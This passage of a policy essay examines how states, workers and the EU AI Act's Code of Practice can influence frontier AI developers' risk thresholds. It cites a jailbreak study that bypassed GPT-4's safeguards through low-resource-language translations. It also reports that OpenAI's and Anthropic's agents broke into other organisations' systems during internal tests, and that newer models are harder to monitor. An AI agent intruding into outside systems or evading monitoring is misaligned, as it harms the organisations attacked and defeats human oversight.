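Kenya's courts might give it more leverage over developers than its labour market does. In a separate case, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan civil society group allege that Meta's algorithms spread hatred during the Tigray war. Gathimba reports that Kenya's High Court accepted jurisdiction because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed. A centre with a few hundred low-paid workers therefore let the court examine the design of a global product. A developer that used annotators in Nairobi might face a similar claim if its model caused serious harm. But the claim would come after the harm, and a developer that saw the legal risk could move its annotation work out of Kenya beforehand.

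### Experts and scarce languages

Some data workers are much harder to replace than content moderators. As models improve, developers need doctors, lawyers and scientists to write difficult questions and judge the answers. In September 2025 xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators and said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. Mercor, an American company that recruits experts for AI developers, said the following month that it paid these experts more than $85 an hour on average, roughly 60 times what Sama's lowest-paid labellers had taken home.

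The higher pay shows that individual experts can bargain well, but their governments gain little leverage from it. OpenAI built HealthBench, a 2025 test of AI models' medical answers, with 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries. If one country had forbidden its doctors to take part, OpenAI could have recruited a few more from the other 59.

Languages are a better argument for national leverage, because most speakers of Amharic live in Ethiopia and most speakers of Dholuo in Kenya. They also matter for safety. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach got past GPT-4's safeguards for 79% of the harmful requests they tested by trying translations into several languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. To fix such a weakness, a developer needs people who speak the languages.

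A developer can also decide not to bother making its model work well in a country's language. Gathimba describes Ethiopian partners of Meta who said the company was complacent when they reported dangerous posts. If Ethiopia withheld Amharic speakers, a developer might release a model that worked badly in Amharic, and Ethiopians would suffer most of the harm. Ethiopia's threat would be stronger if the same weakness let criminals elsewhere misuse the model, but then the developer could pay Amharic speakers in Washington or London to find it.

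Developers also need human labels for fewer tasks than they once did. In 2022 Anthropic trained a model to be harmless using another model's judgements in place of human ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to reason by attempting mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check. People still have to choose the problems and judge work that has no single right answer, so demand for experts has lasted longer than demand for people who label images. A country that tried to restrict annotation would encourage developers to automate more of it.

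### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees of frontier developers have more power over thresholds than the countries they come from, because they can refuse to do the work. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board that had dismissed Sam Altman resigned. Altman returned within days, and most of the board left. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered the employees jobs, so they had little to lose by leaving.

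In 2026 staff spoke out collectively on safety in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports. The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026). The letter came out a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face.

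The letter was less confrontational than the 2023 revolt. Its signatories asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but did not propose a new threshold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and OpenAI endorsed its aim. Workers and managers were therefore asking Washington to solve a problem no company wanted to tackle alone. They did not ask other countries for anything specific, though an international effort would presumably need some of them.

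Staff may not keep this power for long. OpenAI expects AI to speed up the development of new models so much that the world may need to slow it down, according to an endorsement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to cut the training time of a Gemini model by 1%. As long as such systems need direction, the researchers who can supervise them may become even more valuable. Once the systems can do most of the research alone, a mass resignation would delay the next model much less, and a country's supply of new graduates would matter even less.

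An outside state could strengthen researchers' leverage while they still have some. It could protect employees from dismissal and lawsuits if they report a dangerous model, or offer quick visas to people who resign over safety. Britain could do the most, because many of Google DeepMind's researchers work under British employment law. Some of them have reportedly had contracts that stop them from joining a competitor for up to a year, and a law against such clauses would make it easier for them to leave.

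## The EU Code of Practice and systemic-risk thresholds

Unlike employment law, which can protect a researcher who reports a dangerous model, the European Union's AI Act obliges the developer to make the model safer. The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break it. Its duties concern a model's abilities, so they bear much more directly on risk thresholds than an Irish grid connection or a Dutch export licence does. But the developer still decides, at least at first, how much risk is acceptable.

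### Which models the law covers

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. Those abilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses computing power as a rough substitute. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if it has similar abilities.

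The EU threshold is a tenth of the computing power in California's definition of a frontier model. The 100-megawatt cluster in the earlier permit example would reach it in a little over two days.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but must base the argument on what the model can do.

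A developer whose model passes 10^25 operations in training takes on four duties under Article 55 of the Act. It must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and cyberattack. Passing the threshold doesn't make the model illegal or mean that anyone has found it dangerous. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

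The 10^25 figure therefore determines which developers have to manage risk, but each developer's own thresholds determine when the risk is too high. The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would have to test it even if it were useless to a hacker, and could then sell it. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations might be excellent at hacking, but its developer would have none of the four duties until the Commission designated the model. Lowering the figure would put more developers under the law without making any of their risk thresholds stricter.

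### A voluntary code for compulsory duties

Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk but gives little detail about how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies that detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including AI companies, academics and campaign groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is meant only for models with systemic risk.

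Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers must obey the Act either way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means. A signatory has a clearer way to show compliance, and the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. However, the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has met its legal duties.

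Most of the leading Western developers signed in the summer of 2025.

| Company | Position in August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI | signed the whole Code |
| Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Mistral AI | signed the whole Code |
| xAI | signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Meta | refused to sign |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | not among the signatories |

The other signatories were mostly smaller companies, such as Almawave and Domyn in Italy and Pleias in France. xAI signed only part of the Code, according to a copy of the Commission's list on ciplawyer.cn (2025), so it must prove by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. xAI said that the parts it did not sign would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far.

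Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. He said that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta had its own safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates version 1.1 to 14 July, four days after the Code came out. By not signing, Meta avoided promising the Commission that its framework would follow the Code.

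### The named risks and the framework

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out ten commitments in the safety and security chapter. The process starts with a list of risks. Every signatory must assess four of them:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
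- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

A signatory must also look for other risks, taking account of information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The Code lets the AI Office endorse other bodies as sources of this information and gives the international network of safety institutes as an example. Kenya and Japan belong to that network, so they could in principle use this EU procedure to add a risk to a developer's list, if the AI Office agreed.

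The company then writes a safety framework, which must include its thresholds, the safeguards that go with them, and an estimate of when it will build a model that exceeds the highest threshold any of its models has reached. This estimate could be very useful to governments, which have struggled to act in the few weeks between a developer's first warning and a release. The company must also disclose whether and how governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, though it is free to answer that they don't.

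A signatory must adopt its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting it. It must review the framework at least once a year, or sooner if there is reason to think it inadequate, such as a serious incident. For each update, it must record what changed and why. The AI Office is therefore entitled to an explanation of changes such as Anthropic's rewording of its threshold for new weapons in May 2026.

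### Tiers, acceptance criteria and safety margins

The Code's term for a risk threshold is "systemic risk tier". For each of the four named risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on a model's abilities, with at least one tier above anything the model has reached.

A model can reach a tier and still be safe enough to release. The company must also write acceptance criteria, which explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. For example, OpenAI rated Astra Critical but released it because it judged its safeguards to be sufficient. Under the Code, a signatory has to justify such a judgement for each risk and for the model's overall risk.

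The company must also leave a safety margin for error. Testers may have failed to draw out a model's full ability, the model may improve after the test, and users may find a way around the safeguards. Suppose a company treats a model as dangerous once it completes half of a set of simulated attacks, and its tests have understated past models' scores by up to ten percentage points. A sensible margin would make the company act at 40%. The Code requires a margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" but gives no figure, so the company sets both the threshold and the margin.

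If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must deal with it before proceeding, for example by adding safeguards, limiting who may use the model, or withdrawing it. The company must then assess the risks again. The commitment covers a model's development and use as well as its sale, so on paper it applies to models that a developer keeps for its own research, which the market rules discussed earlier often don't cover.

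On security, the Code comes closer to setting a minimum itself. A signatory must protect an unreleased model against, among others, a criminal group roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. A hostile government could do much more than such a group. The requirement is also probably less demanding than the industry standard Anthropic recommends for models that could help create new weapons.

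### Outside evaluation

A signatory must also have qualified outsiders test the model for each systemic risk. It must give them enough time, staff and computing power, and access to a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code treats 20 business days as enough for most risks. About that much time passed between OpenAI's first public warning about Astra and the model's release, so a developer moving that fast would have to bring in evaluators before its first public warning.

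Evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Accenture could have difficulty meeting this requirement because of its commercial ties with Anthropic, though a firm of its size may not depend on one client.

The Code allows a company to skip outside evaluation if its model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched and found no suitable evaluator. An early public call that stays open for 20 business days counts as a search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. There are few good evaluators, so the second exception could matter a lot.

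Once the model is on sale, signatories must give some independent researchers free access to it. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the researchers' findings for more than 30 business days. AISI relies on developers' goodwill and has no comparable protection in British law.

### Reports to the AI Office

The company puts its results in a Model Report, which it must give the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. It also includes the test results and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days late, provided the company sends a shorter one immediately.

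The AI Office normally sees the full report, but the developer may redact whatever national security laws require it to. For an American developer these include US laws, so the US government could keep the Commission from seeing some of the most important evidence about cyber or biological risks.

Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which run from the moment the company learns that its model was involved.

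| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

Until the company has resolved the incident, it must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These deadlines are strict, but they depend on the company noticing the incident.

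### Who decides what

| Question | Who answers it first | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover this model? | the Act, through the 10^25 presumption | designate a model or reject the developer's objections |
| What ability puts a model in a higher tier? | the developer | demand the reasons and dispute them |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | the developer | evaluate the model |
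| Can the model go on sale? | the developer | demand safeguards, restrict the model or have it recalled |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the arrangement similarly. Providers decide how much risk is acceptable, but they must set their criteria beforehand, which stops them from relaxing the standard as a launch approaches.

The Commission has no thresholds of its own to enforce, but it can argue that a developer's tier is so high, or so poorly justified, that the company has failed in its legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. It could base this argument on the Code's repeated use of the word "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose. A company that disagreed could challenge the decision before the EU's courts, which have not yet ruled on what level of risk from an AI model is acceptable.

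### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can demand documents, test models, restrict their sale and impose fines, and that refusing a request for information is punishable on its own. The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models for it.

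It may need them, because the evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Split evenly across the four named risks, that would be nine people per risk to cover every developer in the EU market. AISI needed five months and two partner organisations to build a single cyber range.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in these dealings.

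One set of requests covered model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

In October, Euronews linked the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic with the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays Euronews's report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the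 EU market, whereas these agents were taking part in internal tests. If the Act does not cover such incidents, the Code's commitments on development and internal use could be hard to enforce.

In Lisbon on 9 November, Virkkunen said that all the companies had answered the August requests and that on 6 November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions specifically about the incidents, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

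Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her remarks). This seriously weakens a system built on self-reporting, because a five-day deadline is of little use if it starts months after the attack.

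Virkkunen said the Commission always begins with requests for information and can open investigations later. By early December it had announced no evaluation, sales restriction or fine against a frontier developer under these rules. The latest step under the AI Act, on 2 December, was a ban on systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The AI Office will help enforce the ban, but this gives it no new power over risk thresholds.

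The AI Office's powers over some finished products have grown, however. A July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, put it in charge of certain systems that a company builds on its own model, probably including ChatGPT. For these systems, the Office can carry out inspections and impose penalties that build up over time, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An inspection of a chatbot might well uncover evidence about the model behind it.

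### What a fine would cost

The AI Act caps fines for general-purpose model developers at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with steady sales, 3% is about eleven days' revenue. By comparison, the Act allows fines of up to 7% for violating its ban on sexual deepfakes.

A fast-growing company loses less, because the fine depends on last year's sales. If its sales are now *g* times as high as they were then, the maximum fine in days of current sales is

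365 × 0.03 / *g*

Suppose a developer sold $20 billion of services last year and is now selling at a rate of $60 billion a year. The maximum fine would be $600 million, which is less than four days of sales at the current rate.

Even so, the maximum fine of $600 million is twice the $300 million it cost to move a threshold in the earlier bargaining example. Refusing can still be cheaper, because the developer may not be fined. If it sees a 40% chance of the maximum fine, its expected loss is $240 million. It may also expect a smaller fine, and years of litigation before it pays.

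Withdrawal from the EU market would cost much more than a fine. If the same company made a fifth of its current sales there, it would lose about $33 million a day, and after 19 days its losses would exceed the largest possible fine. A three-month withdrawal would cost $3 billion. Even a 5% chance of this adds $150 million to the expected loss, which brings the total to $390 million and makes it cheaper to concede.

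The shortage of computing power, which Leicht thinks weakens foreign regulators, would reduce this figure without changing the result. If the developer could sell half of the freed capacity elsewhere, its total expected loss would still be $315 million. A small chance of withdrawal can therefore matter more than a much larger chance of a fine, if the developer believes the chance of withdrawal is real.

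The Commission has some reason not to block a model that is already in use. European companies and hospitals would lose a tool they rely on, and Washington might retaliate. The Commission could more easily block a new model that nobody in Europe uses yet, while leaving its predecessor on sale. European customers would lose only the improvement, and the developer would fall behind any rival whose new model the Commission had allowed.

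### Does the Code constrain thresholds?

CSET thinks the Code goes beyond existing industry practice, and several parts of it limit where a developer can set its thresholds. For example, a signatory must have tiers for manipulation, a risk for which OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has no threshold. Google DeepMind added one to its own framework in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared, though the timing alone does not show that the Code was the reason.

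The Code also makes it harder for developers to cite competition as a reason for weakening safeguards. It has no equivalent of OpenAI's clause on loosening safeguards when a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them. OpenAI could argue that its model adds little danger when a similar one is already available, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that the risk was acceptable, and a rival's lack of safeguards would not be enough on its own.

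The Code could also constrain developers more over time, because it requires their frameworks to be "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond accepted best practice. If one company finds a better way to detect dangerous biological knowledge, its competitors may have to improve their own tests. No developer would then bear the burden of the stricter method alone, which would partly answer Anthropic's objection to acting first.

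Sceptics can reply that a company still chooses the most important number, its own risk threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published thresholds before the Code existed, and much of the Code's process resembles what they were already doing. Developers send the AI Office a Model Report when a model goes on sale, but they don't have to wait for the Office's approval. Meta has refused to sign the Code and can still sell its models in Europe.

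Three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, make a related criticism in an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to check companies' claims about computing power and test results. The signatories, who include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

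The sceptics' view fits the first four months of enforcement better. The Commission has obtained information that no other outside government can legally demand, but nobody has shown that it caused a developer to lower a threshold. OpenAI released a model it rated Critical a month after the Commission's powers began, with no publicly reported objection from the AI Office.

The Commission could still do more without setting its own thresholds, because it has the full frameworks of several competing developers. Suppose one company considers a model dangerous when it solves 40% of a set of expert hacking tasks, and another only when it solves 70%. The Commission could ask the second company why it accepts a level that its competitor considers dangerous, and test the model itself if the answer was poor. A developer would find that question harder to dismiss than a threshold chosen by the Commission.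 The August requests, as Virkkunen described them, covered security, outside testing and monitoring, but not companies' reasons for setting their tiers where they did.

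## Whether one market's rules change models everywhere

If the Commission persuaded a developer to lower one of its tiers, the developer could apply the stricter tier to every customer or only to Europeans. Companies have often chosen to follow strict EU rules everywhere. In 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's new data-protection law, the GDPR, to its customers worldwide. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect. Her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020) also describes how EU rules spread when other governments copy them into their own law.

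Whether European rules change the model itself matters most to countries that could never put much pressure on a developer themselves. If they do, people in Kenya or Chile get a safer model without their governments doing anything. They gain very little if the rules change only the paperwork that a developer sends to Brussels.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford thinks a market's rules spread through companies when the market is large, its regulators are capable, its rules are strict, its customers cannot move, and the product is costly to vary between markets. Frontier models meet some of these conditions much better than others.

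In *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (2026), Joel Christoph of the Harvard Kennedy School puts the EU market at 450 million consumers. Leaving it could cost a developer far more than the largest fine. The EU is weaker on enforcement, because the Commission has strong legal powers but few people to evaluate models.

A market's rules must also be stricter than those elsewhere, or companies would have no reason to treat them as the standard to meet. The EU's Code of Practice is strict about procedure but lets each developer choose its own risk tiers. So far, the EU has set no limit on model ability that could spread to other markets.

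European customers cannot easily move. A bank can shift a deal from Frankfurt to New York to avoid a financial rule, but a hospital in Lyon can't relocate to avoid an AI rule. The AI Act covers any general-purpose model that a developer offers in the EU, so the developer can't escape it by training the model in Texas.

Bradford's last condition is that making separate versions costs more than following the strictest rule everywhere. A chemical company that would need a second production line may make the European version for everyone, while a phone company can put a different plug in the box for each market. Researchers disagree about which case an AI model resembles.

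### One model or two

Christoph argued in April 2026 that compliance with AI rules is divisible, meaning that a company can comply in one market alone. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his reasoning, companies obeyed the GDPR by rebuilding the systems that collect and store personal data, and then had no economic reason to keep weaker ones for other countries. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and give Europeans fuller risk assessments and disclosures, which cost little compared with building the model.

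Iradukunda reached the opposite conclusion in a 2025 essay for the ILINA Program, an African research group on AI safety. According to Schwab and colleagues, the essay argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that customising models for each market would cost too much. The Code would then become a worldwide minimum for the companies that signed it. Leicht also thinks separate products are infeasible, but doubts the EU could enforce a rule that developers found burdensome.

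The two positions are closer than they look because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, for which the EU may eventually require safeguards that change the model itself. He thinks this will influence developers only if the EU specifies the safeguards before companies build compliance systems around their own interpretations. The EU had not done so by September, when Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act provider briefing* (2026) found that many of the issues most important to developers were still unclear.

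Only some of the Code's example safeguards would necessarily change models outside Europe. BCLP's *The EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists cleaning the training data, changing the model's behaviour, releasing it in stages, and giving safety tools to companies that build on it. Cleaner training data affects every copy of the model, but a developer could limit a staged release or a set of tools to Europe.

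A developer will usually compare the sales it would lose by following one market's rule everywhere with the cost of making a separate version for that market. Suppose that following a European rule everywhere would lose it $40 million in sales outside Europe. If the rule requires a filter, and switching the filter on by country costs $2 million, the developer will keep two versions. If the rule requires removing certain biology papers before training, a second training run might cost $500 million, so the developer will sell the European version everywhere. These figures are invented, but the real costs of filtering by country and training a second model probably differ at least as much.

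Developers could limit changes in a model's behaviour to one market, but they have some reason not to. Late in training, developers often teach a model to refuse certain requests, and repeating that stage for one region may be fairly cheap. But each regional version would then need its own safety tests, which makes a separate version less attractive.

A developer might also leave its model unchanged if companies could more easily comply in the products they built on it. Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written before the AI Act became law, warned of this possibility, though it considered a Brussels effect plausible for some general-purpose systems. Those companies might still demand a compliant model in their contracts, and a developer might comply everywhere because customers would see compliance as a sign of quality.

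### Four ways to comply

A **disclosure document** is the easiest thing to confine to Europe, because a developer can write its Model Report for the AI Office without changing its thresholds anywhere. The report could still help other governments. In his February article, Christoph proposes that every report include a standard summary of the model version, the evaluators' access, their methods for drawing out the model's abilities, their statistical tests and the risks they examined. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge the results without repeating the evaluations. It would still have to decide how much risk to accept and persuade the developer to agree.

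A refusal filter can be a separate program that blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model, so a developer can turn it on for European customers only. OpenAI did something similar in April 2023, when it added an age check for new users in Italy to satisfy the country's data-protection regulator. A regional filter would leave thresholds elsewhere unchanged. It would also do little to protect Europe, because a criminal in another country could use the unfiltered model to attack a German hospital, and the AI Office could fairly argue that the filter does not reduce the risk to Europe at all. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, this cross-border risk is a better argument for a single worldwide standard than the cost of making two versions.

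A **change in training** would reach everyone who uses the model. If a developer removed data about dangerous viruses, Kenyans would get the safer model too. But the developer's threshold could stay the same, with the new model falling below it. The threshold would move everywhere only if the EU got the developer to act at a lower level of model ability and the developer could not confine that action to Europe. Pausing training is one such action, and protecting the model against theft is another, because a thief can use a stolen copy anywhere.

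A developer can avoid a European rule, at least for a while, by **delaying or withholding release** in the EU. Google released its Bard chatbot there in July 2023, two months after most of the world, because Ireland's data-protection regulator had wanted more information. In 2024 Meta refused to license the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 to people and companies based in the EU. Neither dispute was about catastrophic risk, but a developer could respond to a safety rule the same way. Its thresholds elsewhere would not change unless it later decided to comply to recover lost European sales.

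### What other governments have enacted

EU rules could also spread if other governments copied them, but few have copied the AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* finds that Peru has two laws that resemble it, and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Chile's bill also follows the Act closely, according to an expert Schwab and colleagues consulted, but the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill. Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* argues that the Act's influence abroad fits a looser pattern called experimentalist governance, in which authorities try different rules and learn from one another's results.

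The most detailed evidence comes from the August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues, which covers twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers examined laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills, and found 101 that dealt with general-purpose AI. They divided these into separate provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents, and recorded who had to do what under each provision and whether it was legally binding. They also recorded when a full search found nothing on a subject. An AI model proposed the coding for most entries, a researcher checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

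Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. The EU and Brazil hold more than half of the 85 binding provisions, and ten jurisdictions have none. The paper identifies 136 evaluation provisions in sixteen jurisdictions, but only six are binding, and only four of those require anyone to carry out an evaluation. The paper's abstract reports no binding evaluation duty on a model developer outside the EU, although South Korea is a possible exception.

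Governments have mostly built their own ability to examine models. Thirty of the evaluation provisions assign evaluation to a national authority. Another 23 create safety institutes, testing programmes and similar bodies without requiring any company to take part. Canada, for example, is expanding its institute. A Canadian expert told the researchers that a general AI law was unlikely because the government wants to commercialise the technology.

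Schwab and colleagues suggest that governments are using the institutions and relationships they already have. A central bank can make rules for its banks and a ministry can set conditions for its suppliers, but neither has much authority over a developer in California. Schwab and colleagues conclude that many countries could make the fastest progress by attaching legal consequences to evaluations they already carry out.

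None of the 127 prohibitions in the study defines a level of model capability at which it takes effect. A developer could therefore obey all of them worldwide and still have no reason to change its own thresholds.

The study is a working paper that is still open to comments, and its data are still being revised. It uses a deliberately chosen set of jurisdictions, so its percentages don't describe outside states in general. Its categories come partly from EU law, which makes the EU look more complete. It covers legal texts, not what companies do in response. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so the 22% may understate how much influence some governments have.

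### South Korea, Kenya and Nigeria

South Korea is the best test of whether a smaller market can impose duties on developers. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and requires AI companies to assess and manage risks. Schwab and colleagues found that only South Korea and the EU base duties on a property of the model itself, such as the computing power used to train it. The Korean Act also requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative whom the government can hold responsible.

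The study is inconsistent about whether the Act requires developers to evaluate their models. Its abstract implies that the Act doesn't, but a later section counts Article 30 as a binding evaluation duty for the model's developer. Article 30 requires companies to make an effort to have "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in health care or hiring, verified or certified in advance. That is a weak obligation, so the abstract is probably closer to the truth.

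The Act also fails to name any catastrophic risk, such as biological weapons or loss of control, or to create a channel for reporting serious incidents. Völkerrechtsblog points out that it leaves many details to later regulations and guidelines. In the summer of 2026 the government was consulting on one such measure, for developers of the most powerful models.

The Act's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which a developer selling $60 billion of services a year takes in every ten seconds or so. South Korea has therefore shown that a middle power can pass a law aimed at the makers of powerful models, but not that it can make them do anything expensive. If developers comply, it may only be because complying costs them little.

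Kenya and Nigeria have proposed bills with more demanding rules. Both bills would require AI providers to assess risks and would have a regulator accredit independent AI auditors. Kenya's would also create a regulator with enforcement powers. Neither bill had become law by 30 July 2026. Schwab and colleagues note that several of the countries drafting the strictest duties have relatively small AI industries, while richer countries with more AI companies often prefer voluntary rules. They leave open whether one causes the other.

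Bradford's first condition would apply to these bills. If Kenya demanded a costly change to a model, the developer could stop selling there and lose little. But compliance would cost almost nothing if Kenya asked only for the test results that the developer had already sent to the AI Office. Christoph expects this kind of reuse to appeal more to countries that import AI than to countries that want to build their own.

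Iradukunda suggests that Kenya could also use the Commission's powers. As Schwab and colleagues describe it, a country would keep a database of serious AI incidents, sorted into the Code's categories of harm, and share it with the AI Office, which could then investigate the developer. A Kenyan report might lead to a change that Kenya could not have obtained alone. But the AI Office would decide which reports to pursue, and its duty is to protect Europeans. Kenya would also have to start collecting reports, since the reporting channel promised in its national strategy does not yet exist.

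## Small states, tobacco companies and retaliation

A country that enforced its own AI rule, instead of passing reports to Brussels, could expect opposition from the developer and perhaps from the US government. The most encouraging precedent is from tobacco, where Uruguay won a dispute with Philip Morris International over its packaging rules. Uruguay has about 3.5 million people, and the company's annual sales, including excise taxes, exceeded the country's economic output when it challenged the rules in 2010. Governments have had less success in recent disputes over technology, mainly because the US government has sided with the companies.

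### Uruguay's cigarette packets

Uruguay's first rule, from August 2008, allowed only one version of each cigarette brand, so that companies could not use colours and names to suggest that some versions were less harmful. Philip Morris had to drop its Light Blue and Fresh Mint cigarettes and keep only Marlboro Red. A June 2009 decree increased the health warnings from 50% to 80% of the packet.

In February 2010 three Philip Morris companies took Uruguay to arbitration at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, part of the World Bank Group. They used an investment treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay that lets companies bring claims directly against a government. IISD's *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* explains that the companies accused Uruguay of expropriating their brands and treating them unfairly. They wanted about $25 million and the repeal of both rules, according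 to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2016).

The tribunal dismissed every claim on 8 July 2016, more than six years later. It decided that a trademark owner can stop others from using the mark but has no absolute right to use it free of regulation. It also assessed Philip Morris's business in Uruguay as a whole, instead of treating each discontinued version of its cigarettes as a separate loss, and found no expropriation because the business had kept enough of its value. The tribunal added that the expropriation claim would have failed anyway, because Uruguay had acted in good faith to protect public health and its measures were proportionate and did not discriminate.

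Philip Morris also claimed that it had legitimately expected to keep using its brands. The tribunal replied that only a specific promise from Uruguay could have created such an expectation, and the company had no evidence of one. Crowell & Moring's *Highlights and Implications of ICSID Tribunal Arbitral Award Against Subsidiaries of PMI* (2016) notes that the majority gave Uruguay a "margin of appreciation", or some freedom to judge what public health required.

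Gary Born, the arbitrator Philip Morris had chosen, agreed with most of the award. But according to IPKat (2016), he thought the rule against multiple versions was arbitrary because companies could evade it with "alibi brands", slightly different designs that had the same effect. He also objected that two Uruguayan courts had given contradictory reasons for rejecting the company's challenge to the 80% warnings. The other arbitrators found the contradiction unusual but not serious enough to be a denial of justice.

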